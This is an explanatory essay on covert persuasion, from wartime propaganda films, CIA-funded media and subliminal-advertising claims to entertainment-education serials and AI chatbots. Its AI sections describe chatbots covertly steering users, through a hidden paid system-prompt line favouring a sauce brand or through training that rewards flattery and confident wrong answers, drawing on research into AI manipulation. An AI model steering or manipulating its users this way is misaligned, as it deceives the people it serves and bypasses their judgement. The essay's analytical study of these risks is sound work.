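# Hidden persuasion in AI outputs, from wartime film to chatbots

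## What makes persuasion hidden, and how its effect is measured

Covert persuasion is communication that changes what people believe, want or do while its source, purpose or method stays hidden from them. Film-makers, broadcasters and advertisers practised it long before computers, usually by placing a message inside something the audience wanted for other reasons. It is now also possible in the answers of AI chatbots, which people consult about work, health, shopping and politics. Philosophers disagree about when such influence amounts to manipulation, but experiments can often show whether a message had an effect.

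Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a week of family dinners and gets a plan that is varied, affordable and easy to cook. Four of the seven recipes call for the same brand of tomato sauce, whose maker pays the company that runs the chatbot.

The user may not know who is speaking, because the plan reads as the chatbot's own answer although a sauce company has paid for a place in it. The user may also not know that the speaker wants to sell sauce as well as feed a family. The user may not notice how the message works either. The brand is listed as an ingredient like the onions and the rice, so a user who copies the list into a shopping app never compares sauces.

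Readers can discover the source, purpose and method separately. If a line under the plan named the sauce company as sponsor, readers would know the source, and those with some persuasion knowledge (what people know about persuaders' aims and tactics) would guess the purpose. They still wouldn't know which recipes the money had changed. A supermarket's own chatbot doesn't hide who owns it or that the owner wants to sell, but it can still favour a product through the order of a list.

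Some writers use "persuasion" only for appeals to reason. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses it for any influence on belief or action that a person could in theory resist. The broader sense suits this subject because good and bad reasons appear together. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement. Deception plants a false belief. The meal plan would be deceptive if it falsely claimed that the sauce had less salt than its rivals. Steering is any systematic push by an AI system on its users' views or choices, whether or not anyone intended it. The plan would still steer users if nobody had paid and the chatbot named the brand only because the brand appeared often in its training text.

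### What counts as manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly exploits a weak point in how someone makes decisions, and the influence is hidden if the target is unaware of it and could not easily discover it. Persuasion, in the narrow sense of offering reasons, happens in the open, as does coercion, which leaves a person only one acceptable option. Deception is one kind of manipulation. Other kinds play on emotions or on cognitive biases, the mental shortcuts that mislead people in predictable ways. On this view a nutrition label does not manipulate, but a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level plausibly does, even if the benefit justifies it. The ingredients list in the meal plan looks much like that cafeteria shelf, with a seller choosing the arrangement.

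The main objection is that people commonly call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative, even though the target usually notices them. The philosopher Robert Noggle gives these examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026). Susser and his co-authors had anticipated the objection, and suspect that most open guilt-trippers tried to hide their strategy and failed. That may be true of some guilt trips, but it does not fit Noggle's example of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone and hides neither the tactic nor the aim.

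Other philosophers hold that the intention must be hidden. Radim Belohrad argues that manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield argues that they use methods that let them deny their aims. The meal plan fits this view well, because a user can read the brand's name in four recipes without suspecting a payment. The nagging teenager is still a counterexample.

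Noggle's own account of manipulation does not require it to be hidden. In *Manipulation in Politics* (2021), he starts from the loose idea of getting people to do something they were not at first inclined to do, which by itself would also cover honest argument. In his narrower "Mistake Account" of 2025, manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Trickery does this by producing a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an unwarranted fear, and pressure does it by getting a person to choose against their own better judgement. Concealment helps with trickery, but pressure can work openly. Noggle concedes that his claim about pressure may not convince everyone. Shlomo Cohen, also writing in 2025, doubts that any strict definition will work and treats manipulation as a cluster of features, including lack of transparency, that a case can show to varying degrees.

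AI systems add a difficulty because they can push people in a direction that no person chose. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) breaks the problem into four parts.

- **Incentive.** A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. On a diagram of causes, a path runs from the system's action, through the person's state, to the reward. A chatbot that earns reward for high ratings can raise them with better dinners or by flattering the cook, and having the incentive does not mean that the system will act on it.
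- **Intent.** Carroll and colleagues mean behaviour that one can understand as the product of reasoning or planning about an objective, and they make no claim about a mind. Researchers have no agreed way to measure it. One proposal is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts so as to keep its influence.
- **Covertness.** This is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
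- **Harm.** An action harms people if they would have been better off without it, which requires a judgement about what "better off" means.

Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. In their terms, a person who knows about the influence is persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. A parent who gives in to nagging over a phone would then count as coerced, which seems too strong a word.

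Whether manipulation requires intent is as contested as whether it must be covert. Noggle describes an algorithm that tests variations of a website and keeps whichever ones sell more. It could settle on tricks that would plainly be manipulation if a human designer had picked them. One response is to drop intent from the definition, and another is to deny that the algorithm manipulates. Michael Klenk proposes carelessness as the test, so that influence is manipulative when it is exerted without regard for whether it gives people reasons. The word "steering" leaves the question of intent open, so it is safer for an effect whose cause nobody has traced.

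El-Sayed and colleagues define rational persuasion and manipulation by the output, without reference to a state of mind. Rationally persuasive output offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. They discuss covertness but do not make it a condition of the definition. They admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach may cite solid evidence for exercise and shame the client's body in the same session. Rational persuasion can also lead to a bad result, as when someone has excellent reasons to give a child a nutritious meal but does not know that the child is allergic to it.

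Hiding something is therefore different from bypassing someone's judgement. A company that secretly pays for an accurate, well-argued article persuades covertly, but it gives readers reasons they can weigh. The teenager, by contrast, hides nothing but offers no reasons.

### Where a purpose can enter a chatbot

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model behind today's chatbots, first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, including novels and web pages in which people manipulate each other. Carroll and colleagues note that a model can learn to imitate this manipulation. Developers then train the model on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers use those predictions to train the LLM to give answers that score well. This rewards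 whatever people approve of, which may include a confident tone even when the answer is wrong.

Companies also train models towards written aims. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the maker of ChatGPT wants its models to behave. It combines fixed rules with defaults that users or developers can override. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* ranks instructions by priority, with those from the platform (OpenAI itself) first, then those from the developer who builds a product on the model, then those from the user.

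Developers give many of their instructions in a system prompt, which the model processes together with the user's question and the user normally does not see. A single sentence there, telling the model to prefer one brand in recipes, could serve the sauce company's purpose. The operator can easily add or delete that sentence without retraining the model. A tendency from training is harder to find because it is spread across the billions of numbers that make up the model, rather than written in a sentence.

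In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It also says it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit rather than for revenue. The promise about system messages does not cover a recipe app that another firm builds on the same model. OpenAI says that only explicit instructions can override defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity, and that this keeps any shift transparent. But the person reading the answer may not see those instructions. The company also acknowledges that training sometimes teaches behaviour it did not intend, so even a sincere promise about its purposes does not guarantee how a model will behave.

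### How researchers measure an effect

Suppose 1,000 people ask for a meal plan. A computer assigns each of them at random to one of two chatbots, which are identical except that one has the sentence about the sauce in its system prompt. The 500 people who get the neutral version form the control group. Chance alone decides who lands where, so the groups should be alike on average in taste, income and fondness for tomato sauce, and a difference between them afterwards, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the sentence. Everyone then rates the brand from 0 to 100 and picks a free jar of sauce from a shelf of several brands. The invented results look like this:

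| Outcome | Neutral plan | Plan favouring the brand | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating, 0–100 | 50 | 54 | 4 points |
| The same ratings, with a standard deviation of 20 | – | – | 0.2 SD |
| Share choosing the brand's jar | 20% | 25% | 5 percentage points |

The standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out the answers are. Dividing the 4-point difference by the SD of 20 gives 0.2 SD, which researchers can compare with results from a survey that used a seven-point scale. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the neutral group to about its 58th percentile. The figure depends on the people as well as the message. If they had agreed more closely about the brand, with an SD of 10, the same 4 points would have been 0.4 SD. The jar results can also mislead, because a headline could report a rise from 20% to 25% as either 5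 percentage points or a 25% increase in the number of people choosing the brand.

Chance leaves some uncertainty around both results. With 500 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the ratings runs from about 1.5 to 6.5 points, which excludes zero. For the jars, it runs from just below zero to about 10 percentage points. A researcher could report only the ratings to present a striking result, or only the jars to reassure the public. Preregistration guards against this by having researchers publish which outcomes they will compare, and how, before they collect the data.

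What the difference between the groups means depends on what the control group receives. If the controls had received no plan, the comparison would mix the effect of the hidden sentence with the effect of getting a useful week of dinners. Carroll and colleagues raise the same problem for systems that recommend news or videos. People's views change anyway, often for good reasons, so their starting views make a poor baseline, and it is not obvious what things would look like without such a system.

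A common measure in AI research is belief shift, the change in a person's stated view from before a conversation to after it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that warns users about manipulation, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, and treats belief shift as one of its measurable short-term effects. A shift larger than the control group's is good evidence of influence, but it does not by itself show that the influence was covert or bypassed the person's judgement, because a sound argument also shifts beliefs.

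### Why asking people is a separate measurement

In the invented experiment, 125 people chose the brand's jar after seeing the plan that favoured it, compared with 100 in the control group. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, we can estimate that about 100 of the 125 would have chosen the jar anyway and that the plan changed the choices of about 25, assuming it put nobody off the brand. If all 125 told a researcher that the plan hadn't influenced them, about 100 would be right and 25 would be wrong. Nobody could tell which were which, because no one saw what each person would have chosen with the other plan.

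People can also report influence that didn't happen. Carroll and colleagues warn that asking people whether a system changed their behaviour may itself lead them to say yes, since people tend to agree with what a question suggests. Asking the control group the same question helps show how often this happens. If 30% of the people given the neutral plan say it pushed a brand, and 35% of the other group say the same of theirs, then very few people in the other group actually detected the promotion.

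Self-reports are still worth collecting because covertness depends on what people notice, which a comparison of jars cannot measure. People can notice a sales pitch and still buy the product, or miss the pitch and buy nothing. Whether people also lose autonomy when they are influenced without noticing is a separate question. Susser and colleagues see that loss as the deeper harm of online manipulation. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to them, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims a loss of autonomy has to test for it directly.

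## Wartime films, secret sponsors and the subliminal advertising claim, 1940s to 1960s

### The Office of War Information and Hollywood

In June 1942 President Roosevelt put the radio newsman Elmer Davis in charge of the Office of War Information (OWI), the government's new propaganda agency. Davis said that the easiest way to get a propaganda idea into most people's minds was through an entertainment picture, because they would not realise they were being propagandised. The historians Koppes and Black (1977) quote the remark in *What to Show the World*, their account of how the agency dealt with the film studios.

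Between 1939 and 1941, the film industry's own censors, the Production Code Administration, had tried to remove the political content from anti-fascist films, according to Koppes in *Regulating the Screen*. Once the United States was at war, the government wanted political content in films and a say in what it was.

The OWI opened a Hollywood office and in the summer of 1942 gave the studios a manual with seven questions to consider about every picture. The first was whether the film would help win the war. Others were what wartime problem it would explain, whether an escapist film would give a false picture of America or its allies, and whether the producer was merely using the war to make money. Another was whether the film told the truth, or whether young people would later have reason to say that propaganda had misled them. That question is hard to reconcile with Davis's remark, though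 a truthful scene can still be in a film because an official asked for it.

OWI staff read scripts and suggested changes, including new dialogue. Studios could refuse, but they needed export licences to sell their films abroad, and the agency advised the censors who granted them. Congress cut the OWI's domestic film budget in 1943, but the overseas branch continued the reviews. By the end of the war the reviewers had read 1,652 scripts.

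The agency's existence was public knowledge, but cinema-goers did not know which scenes it had influenced. They heard the speeches from characters in a story that absorbed them, a state psychologists now call transportation. No one knows how far the speeches changed anyone's mind. The files show what officials asked for and what the studios altered, but each film was released in only one version, so ticket sales and fan mail can't separate the effect of a suggested speech from that of the stars, the plot or the week's war news.

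### The Army tests "The Battle of Britain"

The US Army compared men who had seen a film with men who had not. Early in 1942 General George Marshall, the Army's Chief of Staff, asked the Hollywood director Frank Capra for a series of factual films to explain to soldiers why they were fighting. Capra made seven, called *Why We Fight*, from newsreel, animated diagrams, acted scenes and music. Cardwell (1991) notes in *Film and Motivation* that they became required training for every soldier. The government later released them to war workers and the public.

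The War Department assumed that the films would teach recruits the facts of the war, and that knowing these facts would make recruits readier to serve. *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949), by the psychologists Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield, reports the tests of that assumption. Lowery and De Fleur's *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* (1983) summarises the book in detail.

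The most thorough test used *The Battle of Britain*, a film about the German air campaign of 1940. It involved 4,200 men at Army camps, half of whom saw the film. The researchers paired companies whose men were similar in age, region of birth and Army test scores, then showed the film to only some companies. At two camps, 3,000 men filled in a questionnaire before the showing and another a week after it. The remaining 1,200 answered only afterwards, in case a first questionnaire changed how men watched the film.

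The soldiers knew who was showing them the film but not that they were in an experiment. The researchers described the questionnaire as a general opinion survey and padded it with unrelated questions. They printed "REVISED" in large type on the second version to explain why the men had to answer twice. The forms were anonymous, so the researchers matched each man's two forms by handwriting and personal details.

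| Answer given a week after the film | Control group | Saw the film | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The British kept their planes scattered around the airfields, so bombing failed to destroy them | 21% | 78% | 57 |
| The Nazis bombed Britain in order to invade and conquer it | 43% | 58% | 15 |
| Determined British resistance stopped the invasion | 48% | 70% | 22 |
| Would rather join the fighting overseas than serve in the US | 38% | 41% | 3 |
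| Unconditional surrender is important | 60% | 62% | 2 |

Lowery and De Fleur treat a gap of six points or more as too large to be due to chance. By that standard, the film taught facts very well and changed how men interpreted the events it covered, but it did not make them more willing to fight. General attitudes to the British barely changed. The share who thought Britain was doing all it could to win was seven points higher among men who saw the film, but other questions on the same theme showed gaps of only two or three points. Small gaps are also less reliable than a sample of 4,200 suggests, because the researchers assigned whole companies rather than individual men, and men who live and train together tend to share opinions.

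The other films in the series gave much the same results. In June 1949 the Social Science Research Council, which had sponsored the book, summarized its findings as sizeable gains in knowledge, smaller effects on opinion and "little or no effect on motivations".

Hovland's team could not say for certain why the film taught recruits facts but did little to change their attitudes or willingness to fight. Many recruits had followed the war in newspapers and newsreels, so the control group may already have held the attitudes that the film was meant to produce. Few had known details such as where the British parked their planes, which left the film more to teach. Willingness to fight also depends on family, fear of death and other things that a 50-minute film is unlikely to change.

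Suspicion of the film is a weaker explanation. Most men said the film was meant to teach them about the war, but 27% wrote that it was meant to raise morale or, in one man's words, "to make us want to kill those sons of bitches". The men who saw this purpose still tended to like the film. About 65% of viewers thought it gave a true picture, 33% thought it essentially true but one-sided in places, and 2% thought it untrue. These answers don't show whether recognising the purpose weakened the film's effect. The men who recognised it may have differed from the rest in education or in their views of the war, and the researchers hadn't told a randomly chosen half of the audience what the Army's purpose was.

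In 1945 the same research group tested whether apparent balance made a message more persuasive. The Army expected a long war against Japan and wanted soldiers to expect one too. The researchers interviewed 200 men to find out why they thought the war would be short, then prepared two versions of a radio commentary arguing that it would last at least two more years. One version gave only the case for a long war, and the other added four minutes of opposing arguments, each followed by a rebuttal.

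Both versions raised the share of men expecting more than another year and a half of war from just under 40% to 59%, while the control group hardly changed. Among men who had first expected a short war, 48% lengthened their estimates after the two-sided talk and 36% after the one-sided talk. The two-sided talk worked least well on less able men who already agreed with it, and may even have put some of them off. Soldiers who heard it got real counterarguments, but could not tell that the researchers had collected those objections beforehand from similar men so that the talk could answer them.

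### The sleeper effect

The researchers also tested how long the effects of *The Battle of Britain* lasted by giving some companies the second questionnaire nine weeks after the film instead of about one week. The later group remembered only about half as many facts, yet the film's effect was larger in that group on more than half of the 15 opinion questions and smaller on roughly a third. Hovland and his colleagues called this delayed increase the sleeper effect.

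Their best-known explanation was that a soldier might find an argument convincing but discount it because it came from the Army, then weeks later remember the argument and forget why he had doubted it. This fits the original film rather poorly, since nearly all the men who saw it thought it at least essentially true. Lowery and De Fleur mention two other patterns in the data: lasting changes were more likely among men already inclined towards the opinion, and general opinions may have been more likely to grow than specific ones.

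Hovland and Weiss (1951) tested the idea about sources by giving people identical messages attributed to either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy source. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) describe the results of this and related experiments in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*. Trusted sources persuaded more people at first, but their advantage faded, while the effect of distrusted sources held steady or rose slightly. People could still name the distrusted source when asked, so Hovland and Weiss proposed that people remember both the message and its source but stop connecting them, and therefore recall the argument without recalling their doubts about it.

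Later researchers disagreed about whether the effect existed, partly because the name covered two patterns. In a relative sleeper effect, the gap between agreement with a trusted source and agreement with a distrusted one narrows over time. This can happen without anyone being more persuaded, as when agreement with the trusted source falls from 70% to 60% while agreement with the distrusted source stays at 55%. An absolute sleeper effect requires agreement with the distrusted source to rise by more than any change in a control group. A 1973 review recommended that researchers give up on the effect because the evidence was so unreliable.

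Anthony Pratkanis, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues revived the effect in 1988 with 17 experiments. It appeared mostly when people learned of the reason for doubt after the message rather than before it. The researchers proposed that the message and the reason for doubt work like two opposing communications, and that the second fades faster.

Kumkale and Albarracín statistically pooled the results of the available experiments in a meta-analysis. They found that persuasion grew over time only when both the arguments and the reason for doubt made a strong impression at the start. The growth was larger when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when the reason for doubt came after it. The sleeper effect is therefore real, but a distrusted message usually won't grow more persuasive just because time has passed. This matters for disclosure because a sponsor's name in the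 closing credits could lower agreement that evening but make much less difference a month later.

### The CIA, "Animal Farm" and "Encounter"

In the early 1950s the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) paid for an animated film of George Orwell's *Animal Farm*, a fable about a revolution that its leaders betray. The agency's covert action branch sent the money through the American producer Louis de Rochemont, who hired the London studio of John Halas and Joy Batchelor. Audiences in 1954 saw the names of the producer and the animators, but nothing that pointed to the CIA.

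The film also changed Orwell's ending. In the book the other animals look through the farmhouse window at pigs and human farmers dining together, and can no longer tell them apart. The film leaves out the human guests, and the animals rise up against the pigs. This removes Orwell's comparison between the new rulers and the old ones, and makes the story a simpler attack on communism. Daniel Leab's history, *Orwell Subverted* (2007), traces pressure for changes back to the film's American backers.

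E. Howard Hunt, a former CIA officer by then notorious for his part in the Watergate burglary, described the operation in a 1974 memoir. Orwell had been dead for 24 years, and Halas and Batchelor appear not to have known where the money came from. The disclosure changed how historians read the ending more than it damaged the film-makers. No one had measured the film's effect on its audience's opinions, so it can't be compared with the figures for *The Battle of Britain*.

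Exposure of its secret funding did more harm to *Encounter*, a London magazine of politics and literature that the poet Stephen Spender and the American writer Irving Kristol founded in 1953. Its open sponsor was the Congress for Cultural Freedom, an organisation of anti-communist intellectuals based in Paris. The CIA secretly funded the Congress, partly through the Farfield Foundation, which posed as a private charity. Michael Josselson, who ran the Congress from day to day, worked for the CIA.

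The *New York Times* reported the connection in April 1966, and *Encounter*'s editors publicly defended their independence. In early 1967 the American magazine *Ramparts* revealed that the CIA had used foundations to fund a students' association, and further revelations about the Congress followed. In May Thomas Braden, who had directed such operations for the agency, wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that one CIA agent had worked inside the Congress and another had become an editor of *Encounter*. Spender and his fellow editor Frank Kermode resigned, saying they had been misled about the money. Their colleague Melvin Lasky stayed on, and the magazine survived until the start of the 1990s. People still bring up the CIA when they discuss it.

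Most contributors wrote what they believed and gave readers arguments to weigh, but a hidden sponsor can also affect which articles appear. In 1958 *Encounter* turned down "America! America!", the critic Dwight Macdonald's harsh essay on American life, after people at the Congress objected to it. *Dissent*, an American magazine, published it instead. A reader of *Encounter* could judge every essay in an issue carefully and still not know that this one was missing. Exposure led editors to resign, but this isn't evidence that the magazine had changed its readers' politics.

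### Vicary's cinema and subliminal priming

In September 1957 the market researcher James Vicary told reporters that he had found a way to advertise to people without their seeing the advertisement. He said that for six weeks a projector at a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey, had flashed "Eat Popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto the screen during the film, for 1/3,000 of a second every five seconds. According to Vicary, 45,699 people had attended, and sales had risen by about 58% for popcorn and about 18% for Coca-Cola.

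Vicary never published data that would let anyone check these figures. Snack sales vary with the film, the weather and the age of the audience, so even genuine figures could show an effect only when compared with those from similar showings without the flashes. In 1962 he told the trade paper *Advertising Age* that he had collected too little data to be meaningful, and called the whole thing a gimmick.

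By then the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation had tried the method on television. In 1958 it told viewers that it would send a hidden message, then flashed "Phone now" 352 times during a Sunday evening programme. Telephone calls did not go up. Hundreds of viewers wrote in to guess what the message was, and many said they had felt hungry or thirsty, as Vicary's story would have led them to expect.

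*Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes* (Greenwald, Spangenberg and colleagues, 1991) later tested both whether such tapes worked and whether people believed they did. The researchers gave volunteers tapes whose makers promised better memory or higher self-esteem through words too faint to hear, but secretly swapped some of the labels. After a month, neither kind of tape had produced the improvement its maker claimed. But more than a third of the volunteers believed that their memory or self-esteem, whichever was on the label, had improved, even when the tape was the other kind.

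Subliminal stimuli can have small effects under favourable conditions. In *Beyond Vicary's Fantasies* (Karremans, Stroebe and Claus, 2006), students watched a screen closely for a visual task while either the name of an iced tea, Lipton Ice, or a meaningless string of letters flashed repeatedly for 23 milliseconds. When they then chose between drinks, those shown the brand name were more likely to choose Lipton Ice, but only if they were thirsty. In this effect, called priming, one stimulus makes a related idea or response come more readily. The thirsty students already wanted a drink and chose one within minutes, so the result does not suggest that a flash can make someone in a cinema want a drink or remember a brand later.

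A subliminal message is below the threshold of conscious perception, so people cannot detect it however carefully they look. The EU's ban on certain subliminal techniques in AI systems addresses this kind of influence. People often also use the word for product placement or a sponsored story, where anyone can see the message but may not recognise its purpose. Vicary's failure is no reason to doubt that visible messages of this kind can work. The soldiers learned where the British kept their planes from a film they could see and hear in full.

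## Stories written to change behaviour, from 1970s soap operas to AI-written fiction

### Miguel Sabido's method

In 1969 and 1970 Peruvian television ran *Simplemente María*, a soap opera about a struggling single mother who takes up sewing and becomes a fashion designer. Interest in sewing and adult literacy grew, and the Singer company gave the lead actress a gold sewing machine. Singer's sales also rose, although the serial wasn't written to sell sewing machines. Miguel Sabido, a theatre director who worked for the Mexican broadcaster Televisa, thought writers could produce such effects on purpose. Manufacturers pay for commercial soap operas to sell their products, and Sabido used the same kind of story to promote social values, such as learning to read.

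Kriss Barker of the Population Media Center, which produces serials of this kind, sets out the stages in The Communication Initiative's *Sabido Methodology*. A team begins by studying the problem and the audience. For a serial about literacy, it would find out which adults can't read, how this harms them and why they stay away from classes. It also reviews the country's laws and treaties and the positions of religious and political groups. The team uses this material to draw up a "values grid" of positive and negative statements. One pair might be "an adult can learn at any age" and "school is for children".

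The writers then build characters from the grid. Positive characters live by the value and negative characters reject it. Igartua (2025) gives the example of a serial about prejudice, where an openly racist character would be negative and one who speaks up for immigrants would be positive. Transitional characters waver between the two, and the writers expect the audience to learn most from them.

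Sabido drew on the psychologist Albert Bandura, who argued that people learn new behaviour by watching what happens to others. The plot therefore has to show characters being rewarded or punished for what they do. For example, a father who hides that he can't read might lose a job because he can't fill in a form. He might then join a class, drop out when his friends laugh at him, go back, and many episodes later read a letter from his daughter.

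Those setbacks take time, so the serials run for months or years. According to one report summarised by The Communication Initiative, audiences are less likely to react badly to gradual change than to a programme that pushes for change too quickly. Teams often finish 30 episodes before the first broadcast and adjust later ones in response to audience feedback.

Sabido also thought actors affected audiences differently depending on whether they focused their energy behind the eyes, at the base of the neck or in the pubic area. He explained this with Paul MacLean's idea of a three-layered brain. Most neuroscientists have since abandoned that idea, but Sabido's method for building characters doesn't depend on it.

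Televisa broadcast Sabido's literacy serial, *Ven conmigo* ("Come with Me"), in 1975 and 1976. About 840,000 people enrolled in the national literacy programme during that time, roughly nine times as many as the year before. Supporters of the method often cite these figures, but without a comparison group nobody can say how many would have enrolled anyway.

Barker calls the method "a system that works, time and time again". Tanzania provided a better test than Mexico. In 1993 Radio Tanzania began *Twende na Wakati* ("Let's Go with the Times"), a serial about family planning and HIV, but the transmitter at Dodoma carried other programmes until 1995. Everett Rogers and colleagues (1999) found that the use of family planning rose more in areas that received the serial than around Dodoma. However, nobody had chosen Dodoma at random, so it may have differed from the other areas in ways that affected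 the result.

### Why a story may meet less resistance

People can object to an argument as they hear it, but they are less likely to do so when they are absorbed in a story and wondering, for example, whether a father will get his job back. Green and Appel (2024) call this absorption "transportation" and define it as a state of immersion in which all of a person's mental processes are concentrated on the story's events.

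In 2000, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock had people read a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl at a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed in the story agreed more with beliefs it implied, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom, and marked fewer passages as ringing false. Presenting the story as fact rather than fiction made little difference.

This doesn't prove that absorption changed anyone's beliefs, since people who already feared psychiatric patients may have found the story more gripping. To test this, researchers have to make some readers more absorbed than others and see whether their beliefs change more. *Empowering Stories* notes that Green and Brock's attempts to do this failed in their first three experiments. In some later studies absorption changed but persuasion did not, and the paper calls the evidence that absorption causes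 persuasion sparse.

Michael Slater and Donna Rouner (2002) extended the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of how people respond to arguments. According to that model, people examine an argument closely when the topic matters to them and they are able to think about it. Otherwise they rely on cues such as the speaker's status. In the extended version, a good plot and likeable characters can hold the attention of people who have no interest in the topic. Their absorption also leaves little room to counterargue, or think of objections. *Does the Story Matter?* (2025) reports Slater and Rouner's stronger claim that a person cannot be transported (absorbed in a story) and counterargue at the same time.

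Emily Moyer-Gusé (2008) pointed out that people resist messages in several ways, and that different features of a story may reduce each kind of resistance. A young man might avoid a leaflet about HIV, feel that he is being told what to do (reactance) or assume that the disease happens to others. He may watch a drama on the same subject because he wants to know how it ends. If a character much like him becomes infected, he may feel less safe. If he doesn't see the drama as an attempt to persuade him, he has less to react against, so on this account a story persuades partly because its purpose is hard to see.

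Kurt Braddock and James Dillard pooled the available experiments in a 2016 meta-analysis. They reported the results as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect relationship.

| What the researchers measured | Number of studies | Average correlation with exposure to the story | Approximate equivalent in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 37 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Attitudes | 40 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
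| Intentions | 28 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Behaviour | 5 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

These effects are modest, and the largest rests on only five studies. The effects come from comparing people who encountered a story with people who did not, so they don't show that stories persuade better than arguments. Beliefs can also change without a change in behaviour. Banerjee and Momsen (2025) found that environmental messages written in an unscientific style shifted beliefs more than those in a scientific style, but neither style significantly changed what people did for the environment.

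### Field evidence from Brazil, Rwanda and Nigeria

Brazil's soap operas, or novelas, changed behaviour although nobody designed them to. Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea (2012) looked at 115 novelas that the Rede Globo network had broadcast since 1965. Among the leading female characters under 50, 72% had no children and 21% had one. In 1970 the average Brazilian woman had nearly six children.

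Globo's signal reached different parts of the country in different years, so the economists could compare births before and after it arrived with births in places that did not yet have it. Women who could receive Globo were about half a percentage point less likely to give birth in a given year, a drop of around 5%. An extra 1.6 years of schooling for women was associated with a similar drop. The effect of Globo was strongest among poorer women and women in the middle or late childbearing years.

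Globo may have expanded first into places where families were about to shrink anyway. Two findings make this less likely to explain the whole result. Parents in areas with the signal were much more likely to give children the names of novela characters, and the arrival of a rival network that relied on imported programmes had no comparable effect on births. But the study is observational, because the network chose where to build its transmitters.

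Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2009) ran a randomised trial of *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), a Rwandan radio drama about two fictional communities in conflict. Its producers designed it to reduce prejudice and violence after the 1994 genocide. For a year, groups of neighbours in some places met to hear recordings of it, while groups elsewhere heard a serial about health.

The drama had little effect on listeners' personal beliefs about the causes of violence or about trauma, but it changed their sense of what people around them accepted on matters such as marriage between groups, trust and open disagreement. It also changed their behaviour. At the end of the year, Paluck's team gave each group a stereo and a set of cassettes to share. Groups that had heard the health serial tended to hand the equipment to a local official, while those that had heard *Musekeweya* argued more about what to do and more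 often decided to manage it together.

Fewer than twenty communities took part, so the estimates are imprecise. Everyone also listened with neighbours and could see how they reacted. Someone who hears the same drama alone doesn't learn what the neighbours think of it, and may be less likely to revise their view of local norms.

Abhijit Banerjee, La Ferrara and Victor Orozco tested *MTV Shuga*, a television drama meant to change what young people knew and did about HIV. Their trial, reported in 2019, covered about 5,000 people aged 18 to 25 in south-west Nigeria. They randomly assigned each local screening to show either *Shuga* or a drama without the health messages.

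Eight months later, *Shuga* viewers knew more about HIV and were about twice as likely to take an HIV test (roughly 6% compared with 3%). Chlamydia infections fell among women but not among men. Viewers who reported being more involved in the story changed more, though they may already have been more willing to change.

At some screenings the researchers added information about what other young people thought, to test whether perceived norms would increase the effect, but it made no significant difference. Perceived norms seem to have mattered more in Rwanda than in Nigeria, but the subjects, countries and listening arrangements differ too much to say why.

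### The drug office and prime-time television

In the late 1990s, a White House office had a financial arrangement with American television networks over the plots of several popular dramas and comedies, without viewers' knowledge. Daniel Forbes's Salon investigation *Prime-time propaganda* revealed the arrangement in January 2000.

In 1997 Congress approved $1 billion over five years for anti-drug advertising and required networks to give the government a free slot for every one it bought. The networks came to resent this as dot-com companies began competing for airtime. The Office of National Drug Control Policy then offered to accept anti-drug plots in place of free slots. An approved half-hour episode counted as three 30-second advertisements on that show, and an hour-long episode as five. If a half-hour comedy's slots sold for $100,000 each, one approved episode would free $300,000 worth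 of airtime for the network to sell.

Officials or their contractors read many scripts in advance and asked for changes. The original script for an episode of *Smart Guy*, a comedy about a child prodigy, showed two cool, popular children using drugs and alcohol at a party. After the office's comments, the writers made them losers and put them in a utility room. When an executive at the company that part-owned *Chicago Hope*, a hospital drama, asked for an anti-drug episode, the show revived a script its producers had rejected. The office refused credit for *Buffy the Vampire Slayer* because viewers wouldn't connect its supernatural story with real drug use. The Christian Science Monitor's *TV Viewers, Beware* reported that "peer refusal skills" were among the themes that qualified.

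Forbes spoke to about 20 writers, producers and production executives, and all but perhaps one did not know about the money. Like the animators of *Animal Farm*, they had worked on a message without knowing who was paying for it. John Tinker, a *Chicago Hope* producer, said the arrangement "smells manipulative".

Alan Levitt, who ran the campaign, replied that the office offered an incentive but did not dictate content, and that it wanted accurate portrayals of drugs rather than more episodes about them. But the office's own count of shows with anti-drug themes, which included shows that earned no credit, rose from 32 in March 1999 to 109 the following winter. By then, networks had freed nearly $25 million in airtime. Levitt said that the producers shouldn't know about the financial side, because they might think the office was trying to influence them.

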